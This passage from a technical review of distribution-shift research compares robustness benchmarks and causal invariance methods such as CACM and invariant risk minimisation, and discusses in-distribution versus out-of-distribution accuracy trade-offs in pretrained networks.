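An average over shifts also depends on how often each shift occurs. Of the 33 training conditions for each controlled dataset, 21 include a correlation shift, alone or in combination. Jeon and colleagues found that correlation shift was the hardest of the three and that adding another shift to it lowered accuracy very little. A method's average therefore mostly reflects its accuracy under spurious correlations, and a drop in accuracy under diversity shift alone could go unnoticed.

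The results on three real-world datasets are easier to check because each is reported separately. The table gives accuracy for pretrained networks. fMoW contains satellite images from different years and regions, and SagNet trains a network to ignore style.

| Method | iWildCam | fMoW | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 59.5% | 41.1% | 84.4% |
| ResNet50 | 66.8% | 49.8% | 86.8% |
| AutoAugment | 70.2% | 50.1% | 90.6% |
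| L2D | 64.1% | 45.7% | 94.9% |
| SagNet | 69.8% | 49.3% | 81.1% |
| Worst-group training | 63.2% | 49.1% | 81.0% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 57.4% | 30.9% | 85.5% |

Worst-group training beat the ordinary ResNet18 by 3.7 points on iWildCam and 8 points on fMoW, but lost by 3.4 points on Camelyon17. Eight of the 16 training methods had mixed results like this. Seven beat ResNet18 on all three datasets, and one did worse on all three. Gains on one dataset therefore often carry over to the others, but this is far from reliable. The datasets involve different tasks, and the networks were trained separately for each, so the differences may not be due to the kind of shift.

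### The choice of baseline

ResNet18 may be the wrong baseline for these three datasets. Jeon and colleagues state that all algorithms used a ResNet18. But on iWildCam they report that AutoAugment and invariant risk minimisation used 11,640 MiB of memory, exactly the same as ResNet50, while ResNet18 used 3,274 MiB. Worst-group training and SagNet also used very close to 11,640 MiB. If these methods ran on a ResNet50, part of their apparent advantage comes from the larger network.

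When ResNet50 is the baseline instead, only two of the 16 methods do better on all three datasets. These are AutoAugment and ADA, which adds adversarially altered images to the training data. Five methods do worse on all three, including worst-group training, which had looked like a trade-off. The other nine have mixed results. One of them is L2D, which had looked like a general improvement but now gains 8 points on Camelyon17 and loses 3 on iWildCam and 4 on fMoW.

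Pretraining matters in the same way. In the controlled experiments, PnD beat ordinary training by 5.7 points when the networks started from scratch, but lost by 3.9 points when they started from pretrained weights. A researcher could therefore report that PnD improves or reduces robustness, depending on the starting point.

Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, found an even larger reversal when they changed only the size of the network. They added random noise to MNIST digits at ten levels and trained networks on clean digits and digits with the mildest noise. For each algorithm, they trained 20 versions and selected the three that did best at noise level 4. The table gives the average accuracy of those three.

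| Method | Small network, level 4 | Small network, level 6 | ResNet-50, level 4 | ResNet-50, level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.8% | 26.5% | 97.4% | 54.8% |
| VREx | 90.1% | 53.4% | 64.6% | 17.4% |
| Mixup (trains on blends of pictures) | 93.2% | 69.2% | 85.4% | 26.6% |
| Spectral decoupling (penalises large outputs) | 81.7% | 35.7% | 97.8% | 76.5% |

On the same digits with the same noise, VREx beat ERM by 12 points at level 4 in the small network and lost by 33 points in the large one. Mixup also went from well ahead of ERM to well behind it. Some results for ResNet-50 at level 6 varied widely between training runs, but the reversals at level 4 are too large for such variation to explain.

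Different baselines also explain much of the disagreement between Jeon and colleagues and Ye and colleagues. In most of Ye and colleagues' experiments, every network, including the ERM baseline, started from ImageNet weights and was trained with standard augmentation. The baseline therefore already included the two techniques that Jeon and colleagues found most useful, pretraining and augmentation, and the experiments compared what other algorithms added to them.

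The two studies agree fairly well about the specialised methods they both tested. Jeon and colleagues found that SagNet, worst-group training and invariant risk minimisation all came within 1.3 points of ordinary training on the controlled datasets with pretraining. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, all three came within 1.6 points of ordinary training on average in both groups of datasets, except that invariant risk minimisation had a larger lead under correlation shift because of its result on Colored MNIST.

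### Texture, geography and the gap

Conclusions also conflict because researchers measure robustness differently. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) compared methods on new datasets and concluded that none consistently improved robustness. One dataset, ImageNet-R, contains paintings, toys and other renditions, whose textures differ from those in photographs. Another contains pictures of shop fronts. Networks learned from pictures taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada, then had to recognise the type of business in pictures from France, where buildings and shop designs look different. The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

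| Training | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-R | Shops, North America | Shops, France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 63.9% | 27.2% | 56.7% |
| With speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 28.5% | 57.4% |
| With repainted pictures | 8.9% | 58.5% | 29.9% | 59.3% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 30.5% | 59.1% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 26.6% | 55.4% |

Geirhos and colleagues used repainting to make networks rely on shape. DeepAugment distorts pictures by passing them through another network with randomly altered weights and signals. Both methods reduced the error rate on renditions by more than five percentage points but increased it on pictures of French shops by more than two.

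These methods increased errors on North American shops by at least as much as on French ones, so they made the networks worse at recognising shops in general, rather than trading robustness to geography for robustness to texture. This is possibly because recognising the type of business depends on lettering and other fine detail, which such distortions damage. AugMix reduced errors in all four columns, though the error rate on French shops was still about twice the rate on North American ones.

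Hendrycks and colleagues also tested networks on DeepFashion Remixed, a dataset of clothes. Pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet raised the score on familiar pictures from 77.6 to 80.8 and the average score on shifted ones from 55.1 to 58.3. They did not count this as evidence of greater robustness, because the gap between the two scores stayed the same. Jeon and colleagues, who looked at accuracy on the shifted data, would have counted it as an improvement. The disagreement about whether methods help broadly is therefore partly about whether general gains in accuracy should count.

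They should matter to someone choosing a model, but not to someone who wants to know whether a technique deals with the shift itself. As with effective robustness, though, a smaller gap alone is a poor guide. On ImageNet-R, adversarial training had the smallest gap, 43.5 points compared with 56.0 for ordinary training, because it had made the network much worse on ordinary photographs. Its error rate on renditions was also higher, at 68.6% compared with 63.9%.

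### One training set with several test sets

DeepFashion Remixed is also one of the few datasets here that allow a direct test for a strict trade-off. Hendrycks and colleagues trained all networks on the same 48,000 pictures, in which the clothes were of medium size, partly hidden and not enlarged. They tested each network on eight sets of pictures, each differing from the training data in one respect. The scores below measure how well a network ranks pictures that contain a given type of clothing above those that do not, and higher is better.

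| Training | Familiar pictures | Small clothes | Large clothes | Mostly hidden | Not worn | Strong zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.6 | 39.4 | 73.0 | 41.2 | 50.5 | 73.3 |
| With repainted pictures | 80.2 | 37.6 | 76.5 | 43.2 | 58.4 | 72.5 |
| AugMix | 80.4 | 39.4 | 74.8 | 42.8 | 57.3 | 73.1 |
| Pretraining | 80.8 | 40.0 | 73.6 | 43.0 | 63.0 | 73.9 |
| Larger network | 80.0 | 40.0 | 75.6 | 42.0 | 57.7 | 74.4 |

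Repainting raised the score for large clothes by 3.5 points and lowered it for small ones by 1.8. This looks like a strict trade-off, but the loss is small and the table gives no margins of error. Pretraining and the larger network each improved the score on all eight shifted sets, with no visible trade-off, although several of the gains were under one point.

Li and colleagues found clearer trade-offs between mild and strong versions of a single shift. They trained some networks only on unaltered pictures and others on a mixture of unaltered and strongly altered ones, then tested them all at every strength of alteration. Training on strong noise also protected networks against milder noise, but training on strong rotation did not protect them against milder rotation. Networks trained on upright and strongly rotated digits were sometimes less accurate on slightly rotated digits than those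 trained only on upright ones.

In pictures with simulated low light, training on moderately dark pictures also helped under milder darkness, but training on the darkest ones significantly lowered accuracy under milder darkness and even on unaltered pictures. The baseline was the same and only the training data had changed, so this is a strict trade-off within one kind of shift.

A likely reason for the difference is that features which survive heavy noise also survive light noise. Li and colleagues found that an ERM network relied on small local details, which noise easily destroys, while the network that did best under the heaviest noise relied more on the digits' overall structure. By contrast, rotating a digit further changes how it looks without making it harder to see, so learning to read digits turned by 80 degrees need not help with those turned by 20.

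Whether pretraining helped also depended on the strength of the shift. Li and colleagues took CLIP and networks pretrained on ImageNet, retrained only the last layer on upright digits, and compared them with networks trained from scratch. The pretrained networks were slightly less accurate under mild and moderate rotation but much more accurate under strong rotation.

Most datasets in the large comparisons have each shift at only one strength, so the rankings of methods may not hold at other strengths. Li and colleagues conclude that for some tasks there may be no substitute for training data at the strength of shift the model will face.

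## Whether causal methods avoid the trade-off

The large comparisons found that most methods help on some datasets and have no effect or do harm on others. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) offer a causal explanation in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Many methods push a network's internal representation to be statistically independent of some attribute, such as the colour of a digit or the hospital that supplied an image. The right kind of independence depends on how the attribute came to be related to the label, so a method that always enforces the same kind will be wrong for some datasets. A researcher who knew the causal structure could choose the right kind for each dataset.

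### Four relations between an attribute and the label

Kaur and colleagues assume that the core features cause the label, and that core features and attributes together produce the picture or text the model receives. An attribute does not cause the label but can be related to it in four ways.

- Independent: the attribute has no connection with the label. In Camelyon17, hospitals stain their slides differently whether or not the tissue contains cancer.
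- Causal: the label causes the attribute. The makers of Waterbirds usually chose a background to suit the bird.
- Confounded: a hidden common cause affects both. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give the example of a shopping site where people who review books are more cheerful than people who review clothes, and also give each other more "helpful" votes. Cheerful reviews then have more votes even if tone makes no difference.
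- Selected: the way someone collected the data links the two. If a dataset keeps only reviews that are cheerful or have many votes, every gloomy review in it has many votes.

### Working out the right constraint

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Researchers use rules called d-separation to work out from the arrows which variables are independent. They trace every path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and check whether the variables in between block each path.

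- In a chain, A → B → C, information passes from A to C. For example, infection causes fever and fever causes sweating. Holding B fixed blocks the path, because among patients with the same temperature, infection gives no further information about sweating.
- In a fork, A ← B → C, information also passes unless B is fixed. Age causes both grey hair and poor eyesight, but among people of the same age the two may be unrelated.
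- In a collider, A → B ← C, the path is blocked from the start. Fixing B, or something that B affects, opens it.

Colliders are the least intuitive of these. Suppose half of all reviews are about books and half are about clothes, half of each kind are well written, and a review gets votes if it is well written or about a book. Among reviews with votes, all those about clothes are well written, but only half of those about books are. Looking only at reviews with votes therefore creates a relation between topic and writing quality that does not exist across all reviews.

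Two variables are independent if every path between them is blocked. One path between the core features and the attribute is always core → picture ← attribute, which is blocked because the picture is a collider. The table gives the other path for each relation.

| Relation | Other path from core features to attribute | Independent overall? | Independent among examples with the same label? |
|---|---|---|---|
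| Independent | None | Yes | Yes |
| Causal | core → label → attribute | No | Yes |
| Confounded | core → label ← hidden cause → attribute | Yes | No |
| Selected | core → label → inclusion ← attribute | No | Yes |

In the causal case, the path is a chain through the label, so conditioning on the label blocks it. In the confounded case, the label is a collider, so the path is blocked unless the analysis conditions on the label. In the selected case, inclusion in the dataset is a collider. Every example in the dataset has been included, so the path is open, but conditioning on the label blocks it.

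A representation that contains only core features should have the same independences. In the causal and selected cases, an invariance penalty should therefore compare only examples with the same label, while in the confounded case it should compare examples regardless of label.

Choosing the wrong constraint can rule out accurate classifiers. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, and 95% of the backgrounds match the bird. A perfect classifier labels 95% of the pictures with water backgrounds "waterbird", and 5% of those with land backgrounds. The unconditional constraint requires these two shares to be equal, and no classifier that satisfies it exactly can exceed 55% accuracy. The perfect classifier satisfies the conditional constraint, because its label for each kind of bird doesn't depend on the background. In the review example, the conditional constraint is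 the wrong one, because it would penalise a model for using the quality of the writing.

### No fixed constraint is valid for every relation

Kaur and colleagues consider all the distributions produced by changing the relation between attribute and label while keeping the relation between core features and label fixed. They prove that if a predictor violates any independence that the core features satisfy, its expected loss will differ between some of these distributions. Since no constraint they list holds for all four relations between attribute and label, they conclude that a method with one fixed constraint cannot have a constant loss on every dataset, even when there is only one attribute.

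If the core features differ between domains, for instance because one hospital treats more women, a valid penalty also has to compare examples within each domain.

These constraints are necessary but not sufficient. A network can satisfy a constraint on colour and still rely on an attribute that nobody recorded, such as pen thickness. Even a useless network that gives the same output for every picture satisfies all the constraints.

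The theorem also depends on the core features causing the label. In many tasks the label causes the core features, as a disease causes the signs on an X-ray. The confounded path then becomes core ← label ← hidden cause → attribute. Fixing the label blocks this path because the label is in the middle of a chain. Kaur and colleagues show in an appendix that comparing examples with the same label is then valid for all four relations. For such tasks, one fixed constraint would be enough, provided it compares examples within each domain.

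Kaur and colleagues also apply the theorem to invariant risk minimisation, but their argument here is weaker. The proof relies on their list of constraints, all of which make the core features independent of an attribute or domain. Invariant risk minimisation instead tries to make the label independent of the domain given the representation. The core features satisfy that constraint because their relation to the label is assumed to be the same in every distribution considered, and the method's serious problems have other causes.

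### Accuracy with an adaptive constraint

Kaur and colleagues developed Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM). The user specifies how each attribute relates to the label, and the algorithm applies the corresponding penalty. They tested it on Colored MNIST (a correlation shift), on digits rotated by 15 or 60 degrees in training and 90 degrees in testing (a diversity shift), and on digits with both changes. All three datasets had the label noise of Colored MNIST, which again limits a model that uses only shape to about 75% accuracy.

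| Method | Colour | Rotation | Colour and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 61.9% | 25.2% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 50.0% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| MMD (same features in every domain) | 29.7% | 62.2% | 24.1% |
| C-MMD (same features in every domain, for each label) | 29.4% | 62.3% | 32.2% |
| CACM | 70.4% | 62.4% | 54.1% |

CACM gained almost 40 points over ERM when only colour changed. When only rotation changed, all 16 methods in the full comparison scored between 60.6% and 62.5%, so the correct constraint made no real difference. Training a network to treat digits rotated by 15 and 60 degrees alike does not teach it to recognise digits rotated by 90 degrees. When both colour and rotation changed, CACM was well ahead of ERM but only four points better than guessing.

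The pattern was similar on Small NORB, a collection of photographs of toys. CACM beat ERM by 20 points when the relation between lighting and category changed, by 2 when the camera angle changed, and by 6 when both did. CACM therefore helped mainly under correlation shift. It was never less accurate than ERM on these datasets, but Kaur and colleagues trained a separate network for each task, with penalties chosen for that task, so they did not test whether a single trained network could be more accurate than ERM under one shift and less accurate under another.

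The comparison on coloured digits was also unfair, because CACM received the colour of every training picture while the other methods received only the pictures and their domains. In the rotation test, where all methods had the same information, CACM had no clear lead.

Kaur and colleagues ran an experiment on small NORB that separates the benefit of having this information from the benefit of choosing the right constraint. Lighting predicted the toy's category in the training data but not in the test data, and they tried four versions of the penalty, each using the lighting labels.

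| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM, without lighting labels | 65.5% |
| Penalty comparing all pictures | 72.7% |
| Penalty comparing pictures from the same domain | 76.2% |
| Penalty comparing pictures of the same category | 79.7% |
| Penalty comparing pictures of the same category and domain | 85.4% |

Even the least suitable penalty raised accuracy by 7 points, and the correct one raised it by 13 more. When Kaur and colleagues increased the penalty's weight, accuracy hardly changed with the correct penalty but fell below 40% with a wrong one.

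Results on the original Waterbirds dataset, where every method was given the backgrounds, are harder to reconcile with the theory. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 84.5% for CACM and 66.0% for ERM. On the same measure, C-MMD, which enforces the constraint that the theory recommends here, beat MMD by 77.0% to 68.1%. But DANN, which enforces the unconditional constraint by a different technique, beat its conditional version by 78.5% to 69.9%. C-MMD used the same constraint and information as CACM but scored 7.5 points lower, so part of CACM's lead must come from other details of the training.

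Kaur and colleagues used data that resembled the test domain to choose the settings for all methods in these tests. Someone without such data would probably get lower accuracy.

### Identifying the relation from data

A user can test whether an attribute is independent of the label, because both are recorded. Telling the causal, confounded and selected relations apart is harder. Kaur and colleagues show that it is possible when the core features have the same distribution in every domain, all attributes are recorded, and all those correlated with the label have the same type of relation to it. The procedure then has two steps:

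1. If the label is independent of the domain among examples with the same attribute value, the relation is selected.
2. If it is not, but the input is independent of the domain among examples with the same attribute value and label, the relation is causal. Otherwise it is confounded.

If the core features differ between domains, the data are not enough to answer the question, so the user has to supply the answer. Kaur and colleagues argue that this is much easier than drawing a complete causal graph, since people often know how a dataset was put together.

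One example suggests that it can still be difficult to tell a confounded relation from a causal one. In some medical images, patients who were lying down were more likely to be ill, and Kaur and colleagues classify the patient's position as confounded. But serious illness may well be the reason a patient is lying down, which would make the relation causal. If the signs of disease caused the label, as their main theorem assumes, the two classifications would require opposite constraints.

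### What invariance costs in text models

Veitch and colleagues had already proved the single-attribute version of this result. They started from stress tests, in which someone changes an irrelevant part of a text and checks whether the prediction changes, for example by replacing "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food". They define a predictor f as counterfactually invariant to an attribute Z if

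f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

where X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. Nobody observes both versions of a real review, so a network cannot learn this property directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore derived independences that any such predictor must satisfy and that ordinary data can reveal.

If the label causes the text, as a reviewer's rating of a film causes the words of the review, an invariant model's predictions must be independent of Z among texts with the same label. If the text causes the label, as a review causes its helpful votes, the condition depends on the source of the association between Z and the label. Under confounding, predictions must be independent of Z overall. Under selection, they must be independent of Z among texts with the same label, provided that the association is purely spurious. As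 in the later work, satisfying these conditions does not guarantee invariance.

The experiments trained BERT, a language model, on Amazon reviews of clothes and shoes. In one task the label was whether the product was tagged as clothing, which affects what the reviewer writes. In the other it was whether readers found the review helpful, which depends on the text. The attribute was whether the review was positive, and it agreed with the label in 30% of the training reviews. In the helpfulness task, the ordinary model did worse than chance once agreement in the test set reached 80%. Models trained with the matching penalty were more accurate on the shifted test sets.

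The mismatched penalty could do harm. On the clothing task, when Veitch and colleagues replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa, the predictions of models trained with the unconditional penalty changed more than those of models trained with no penalty. In a dataset of sentence pairs, where the word "not" misleadingly suggests that the sentences contradict each other, the conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the group where it was lowest, but the unconditional penalty did not.

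Even the matching penalty slightly reduced accuracy on reviews like those in training, because the model no longer used a clue that worked there. The loss should be larger if the clue becomes more reliable, for instance if sentiment agrees with the label in only 10% of reviews, so that predicting the opposite of the sentiment is right 90% of the time. Even the correct causal constraint therefore involves a strict trade-off, since it protects against the correlation weakening or reversing but reduces accuracy if the correlation grows stronger.

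Invariant predictors can also discard information that is useful in every domain. Veitch and colleagues suggest that enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. Length then depends on sentiment, so a predictor that is invariant to sentiment has to ignore length, even though length predicts helpfulness in every domain. They prove that the best invariant predictor does not generally have the lowest worst-case loss. It does when the association is purely spurious and some further conditions hold.

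### Too few training domains

Unlike CACM, invariant risk minimisation needs no attribute labels or causal graph, only training data sorted by domain. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) prove in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that it can need a very large number of domains.

In their setup, the label is +1 or −1. Core features are normally distributed around a point that depends only on the label, and environmental features around a point that depends on both the label and the domain. The model receives some mixture of these features and has to recover the core ones.

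As a small example of what goes wrong, suppose there are two environmental features, colour and background, each varying randomly with standard deviation 1. The table gives their averages for label +1, and the averages for label −1 have the opposite sign. The last column gives the best weight on the sum of the two features, which is twice the sum's average divided by the sum's variance.

| Domain | Colour | Background | Sum | Best weight on the sum |
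|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training domain | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Second training domain | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Test domain | −1.5 | −0.5 | −2 | −2 |

Colour and background each vary between the training domains, but their sum is perfectly stable across them. Invariant risk minimisation keeps the sum because it is stable and lowers the training loss. Suppose the data also contain one core feature with an average of 1 and the same random variation as colour and background each have. A model that uses only the core feature is right 84% of the time in every domain. A model that also uses the sum is right 96% of the time in the training domains but only 28% of the time in the test domain.

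A third training domain where both averages were 1.5 would expose the problem, because the best weight on the sum would be 3 there. Each new domain adds one equation that a misleading mixture of features has to satisfy. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, when the input is a linear mixture of the features and data are unlimited, the best solution under invariant risk minimisation is the correct one if and only if

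number of training domains > number of environmental features

This holds for all but a few exceptional arrangements of the domains. Below the threshold, a solution that uses no core features can even have a lower error in the training domains than the correct predictor.

Colored MNIST fits this pattern, with two training domains and one environmental feature, although its features are not normally distributed. Most datasets of photographs don't fit it. Camelyon17, for example, has only three training hospitals, but they may differ in stain, scanner, slide thickness and type of patient.

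### Test data far from the training data

When the input is a nonlinear function of the features, as in photographs, more domains may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only core features on inputs close to the training domains and behaves like ERM everywhere else. The share of training data on which it departs from the correct predictor is at most

exp(−d · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8)

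where d is the number of environmental features and ε > 1 sets the size of the region around each training domain. With d = 100 and ε = 2, that is fewer than four examples in a million. The invariance penalty is therefore almost zero, and a researcher would need an enormous training set to notice any difference. In a test domain far enough from all the training domains, the same predictor gives the same answers as ERM on nearly every input. If the environmental features have also reversed their relation to the label strongly enough, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

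The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and scores well on the training objective, but not that real training would find it. A network might well extend the invariant rule to new inputs because that rule is simpler, but the penalty does not make it do so, because it only measures behaviour on training inputs. As the no-free-lunch results show, behaviour elsewhere depends on the network's other inductive biases.

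Invariant risk minimisation can improve on ERM under correlation shifts. In Colored MNIST, the test pictures are of the same kinds as the training pictures, and only the proportions and labels differ. The penalty can act on all of these kinds during training, yet ERM still fails in the test domain. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore go too far for correlation shifts when they conclude that the method does not fundamentally improve on ERM, on the grounds that ERM already does reasonably well when the test data resemble the training data. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* cites an argument by Ahuja and colleagues that the method can beat ERM only when the domains overlap substantially, as they do in Colored MNIST. An invariance penalty therefore offers little protection against a severe diversity shift.

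### The practical version is weaker than the idea

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* identifies a problem with invariant risk minimization (IRM) that arises even in the simplest correlation shift. The ideal version of IRM requires that no other function of the representation could predict better in any training domain, but the practical version checks only whether rescaling the predictions would help.

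In the paper's example, each input consists of a digit class and a colour. The digit class does not match the label 10% of the time in every domain. The colour does not match the label 20% of the time in one training domain, 25% in the other, and 90% in the test domain. The losses below are half the mean squared error, with labels of +1 and −1.

| Method | First training domain | Second training domain | Test domain |
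|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Ideal invariant risk minimisation | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical version | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predict 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The practical version relies on colour more than ERM does and has a higher loss in the test domain. It predicts 0.96 when digit and colour both point to +1 and 0.29 when only the digit does, while the ideal method predicts 0.8 in both cases. All three methods still follow the digit when the two disagree, so their accuracy is the same. The harm is that the practical version gives correct answers far too little confidence.

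Stronger penalties make this worse because they move the solution further from ERM and towards the flawed one. Adding more domains may not help either. The flawed solution passes the rescaling test at every strength of the colour correlation, and the method will produce it with any number of domains, as long as colour contradicts the label less than 28% of the time in all of them.

When the researchers trained neural networks on coloured digits with these proportions, invariant risk minimisation and ERM had about the same test loss. On the original Colored MNIST, invariant risk minimisation did much better than ERM. But choosing the settings by performance on the training domains would have selected a network with a higher test loss than a model that always predicts 0.

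Small samples cause a further difficulty. Suppose the digit is wrong exactly 25% of the time in each of three training domains, but 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% of the time in the samples, with similar small errors for colour. No useful predictor is then exactly invariant, so a strict version of the method predicts 0 for everything. Something similar may explain why invariant risk minimisation scored 50.0% in the colour test by Kaur and colleagues, since a network that gives every digit the same label has that accuracy.

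Two training domains can be enough for the ideal method to identify every invariance of a whole family of domains. This is true of almost any two domains if there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, and if the probabilities vary with some underlying quantity so smoothly that their behaviour over a small range determines their behaviour everywhere. If the probabilities are only continuous, even infinitely many training domains may not be enough, because the probabilities can vary differently outside the range those domains cover.

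### Causal features compared with all features

Much of the difficulty so far comes from having to discover core features in pictures or text. A table with named columns is easier, because a researcher can ask whether each column causes the outcome. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this approach on 16 tabular prediction tasks. Models that used all the features did better than models restricted to causal ones, both in the training domain and in new domains.

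This is consistent with causal theory. In the example of dust, lung damage and scanner scores, the causal rule did better only after the scanner changed a lot. If most real shifts are milder than that, a model that discards every effect of the outcome will be less accurate in most new domains than one that uses them. A change in one non-causal feature also matters less when a model uses many of them, as long as they do not all change together.

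Defenders of causal methods can therefore reply that the shifts were too mild. The theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues concerns the worst case over arbitrarily large changes, and a comparison across naturally occurring domains includes few very large ones. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but a user who expects shifts like those in the 16 tasks would still do better with all the features.

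Some of the causal labels may also have been wrong, which would make the experiment a poorer test of the theory. If a researcher mistakes an effect for a cause, the "causal" model is exposed to the changes it should resist. If a researcher overlooks a cause, or the table does not record it, the remaining causes may no longer have a stable relation to the outcome. However, anyone using causal features in practice would have to label them in the same way and could make the same mistakes.

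Unrecorded causes can also make non-causal features more valuable after a shift. Suppose the lung model is used in a region where more people smoke, and smoking is not in the data. If this raises average lung damage by 2 units, the squared error of the dust rule rises from 1 to 5, because dust levels don't reflect the change. The error of the combined rule rises only from 0.5 to 1.5, because the scanner detects the damage whatever caused it. If smokers are also more likely to work in dusty places, smoking is a confounder, and the relation between dust and damage can differ between regions. *When Shift Happens: Confounding Is to Blame* (2025) cites Nastl and Hardt.

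The amount of data also matters, and *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) studies its effect. With limited data, a test for invariance may keep an unstable feature or reject a stable one by chance. The census experiment by Aaronson and colleagues suggests a compromise for tabular data, which is to use a moderate number of features. That worked best in the new state, even though nobody had sorted the features into causes and effects.

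## Whether larger pretrained models remove the trade-off

Causal methods require users to know how features or attributes relate to the label. Users may hope that starting from a large pretrained model makes this knowledge unnecessary, since pretraining raised accuracy under many of the shifts in the large comparisons.

In principle, a larger model could remove some conflicts between shifts. Suppose a set of coloured digits has no label noise, and colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in training. A small network that reads shapes correctly 80% of the time gains 10 percentage points of training accuracy by following colour instead. A larger network that reads shapes correctly 99% of the time would gain nothing by making the same switch, so training is less likely to make it rely on colour, and its accuracy should fall less when the colours change.

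Size doesn't help in the same way in Colored MNIST, where label noise makes colour a better predictor of the training labels than the digit itself, even for a network that recognises every digit perfectly. A larger model can therefore remove a trade-off caused by its own errors in recognising the core features, but not one that arises because those features don't fully determine the label.

### No trade-off in 172 pairs of datasets

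In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) looked for trade-offs in image networks pretrained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned each network (continued its training) on one dataset, then tested it on new data from that dataset and on other datasets with the same classes. Their 36 datasets gave 172 pairs of training and shifted test data, and they fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks of nine designs.

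Evidence about a trade-off between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy also bears on conflicts between shifts. If relying on image backgrounds improves accuracy on in-distribution data but lowers it on one shifted dataset, it will probably also improve accuracy on another shifted dataset where the backgrounds still match the labels.

Plots of the two accuracies showed four patterns.

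| Pattern across networks | Example of training and test data |
|---|---|
| Both accuracies rise together | Clip art, then sketches |
| Similar in-distribution accuracy, very different out-of-distribution accuracy | Sketches, then photographs |
| Out-of-distribution accuracy is always very low | Infographics, then quick drawings |
| No clear relation | One wildlife camera, then another |

Miller and colleagues had reported that out-of-distribution accuracy rises steadily with in-distribution accuracy under many shifts. Wenzel and colleagues saw this in only some of the dataset pairs they tested, but they never saw out-of-distribution accuracy fall systematically as in-distribution accuracy rose. They concluded that improving in-distribution accuracy is still a good strategy, and that trade-offs may exist but are probably uncommon in test sets not chosen adversarially.

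Their results give less support to the idea that pretraining makes a network robust in general. Accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet rose almost perfectly in line with accuracy on ImageNet. But after networks were fine-tuned on other tasks, their robustness to the ImageNet shifts predicted their accuracy under new shifts little better than their ordinary ImageNet accuracy did.

More pretraining data didn't guarantee better results either. ViT-B, a vision transformer, had more pretraining data than DeiT, a variant of the same design, but its average error was higher both in distribution (12.4% against 10.1%) and out of distribution (38.4% against 36.4%). The networks' pretraining methods also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data. All nine designs had error rates 26 to 30 percentage points higher on the shifted data than in distribution.

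### How the choice of networks can hide a trade-off

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) answered with a counterexample from Camelyon17, one of the datasets that Wenzel and colleagues had used. It contains tissue images from different hospitals.

They took ten networks of the same design, which the dataset's creators had trained from different random starting points. They retrained only the last layer of each, using one to ten passes through the data and ten new random starting points, to produce 1,000 classifiers. For nearly all of the ten networks, more passes slightly raised accuracy at the hospitals in the training data and lowered it at the new one. The effect was small, and some of it was visible only in enlarged plots.

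Ordinary training tends to produce similar classifiers, so Teney and colleagues also trained last layers in sets of 24 with a penalty for similarity:

loss = classification loss + λ Σ ∇gᵢ · ∇gⱼ

The sum runs over all training images and all pairs of classifiers i and j. The gradient ∇gᵢ measures how strongly classifier i's output responds to each feature, so the product is large when two classifiers respond to the same features in the same way. The penalty therefore pushes the 24 classifiers to use different features. The resulting 24,000 classifiers covered a much wider range of accuracies. For several of the ten networks, as accuracy at the familiar hospitals increased, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell, so the best classifiers for the new hospital were not the best for the familiar ones.

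A hypothetical example shows how a comparison can miss this.

| Network | Passes | Familiar hospitals | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 96.5% | 82% |
| A | 10 | 97.5% | 80% |
| B | 1 | 96.4% | 74% |
| B | 10 | 97.4% | 72% |
| C | 1 | 96.6% | 88% |
| C | 10 | 97.6% | 86% |

Each network loses two points at the new hospital as it gains one at the familiar hospitals. A researcher who trains every network for ten passes sees only the three final classifiers, whose accuracy is nearly equal at the familiar hospitals but varies by 14 points at the new one. Teney and colleagues got the same pattern when they kept only their ten-pass classifiers and plotted all ten networks together. It was also one of the four patterns that Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

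Wenzel and colleagues tried to get variety by using many architectures, but different architectures often learn to rely on similar features. Choosing networks by their in-distribution accuracy makes the problem worse, because it discards networks that are less accurate in-distribution but more accurate on other distributions.

In the 2023 version of the paper, Teney and colleagues added five datasets and found inverse patterns on four. In one task, a small language model was trained to sort abstracts of scientific papers into 172 subjects, then tested on papers from a different period. In this task, the trade-off appeared both across training stages and across training methods. On the fifth dataset, which uses hospital records to predict whether patients will soon be readmitted, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy mostly rose together.

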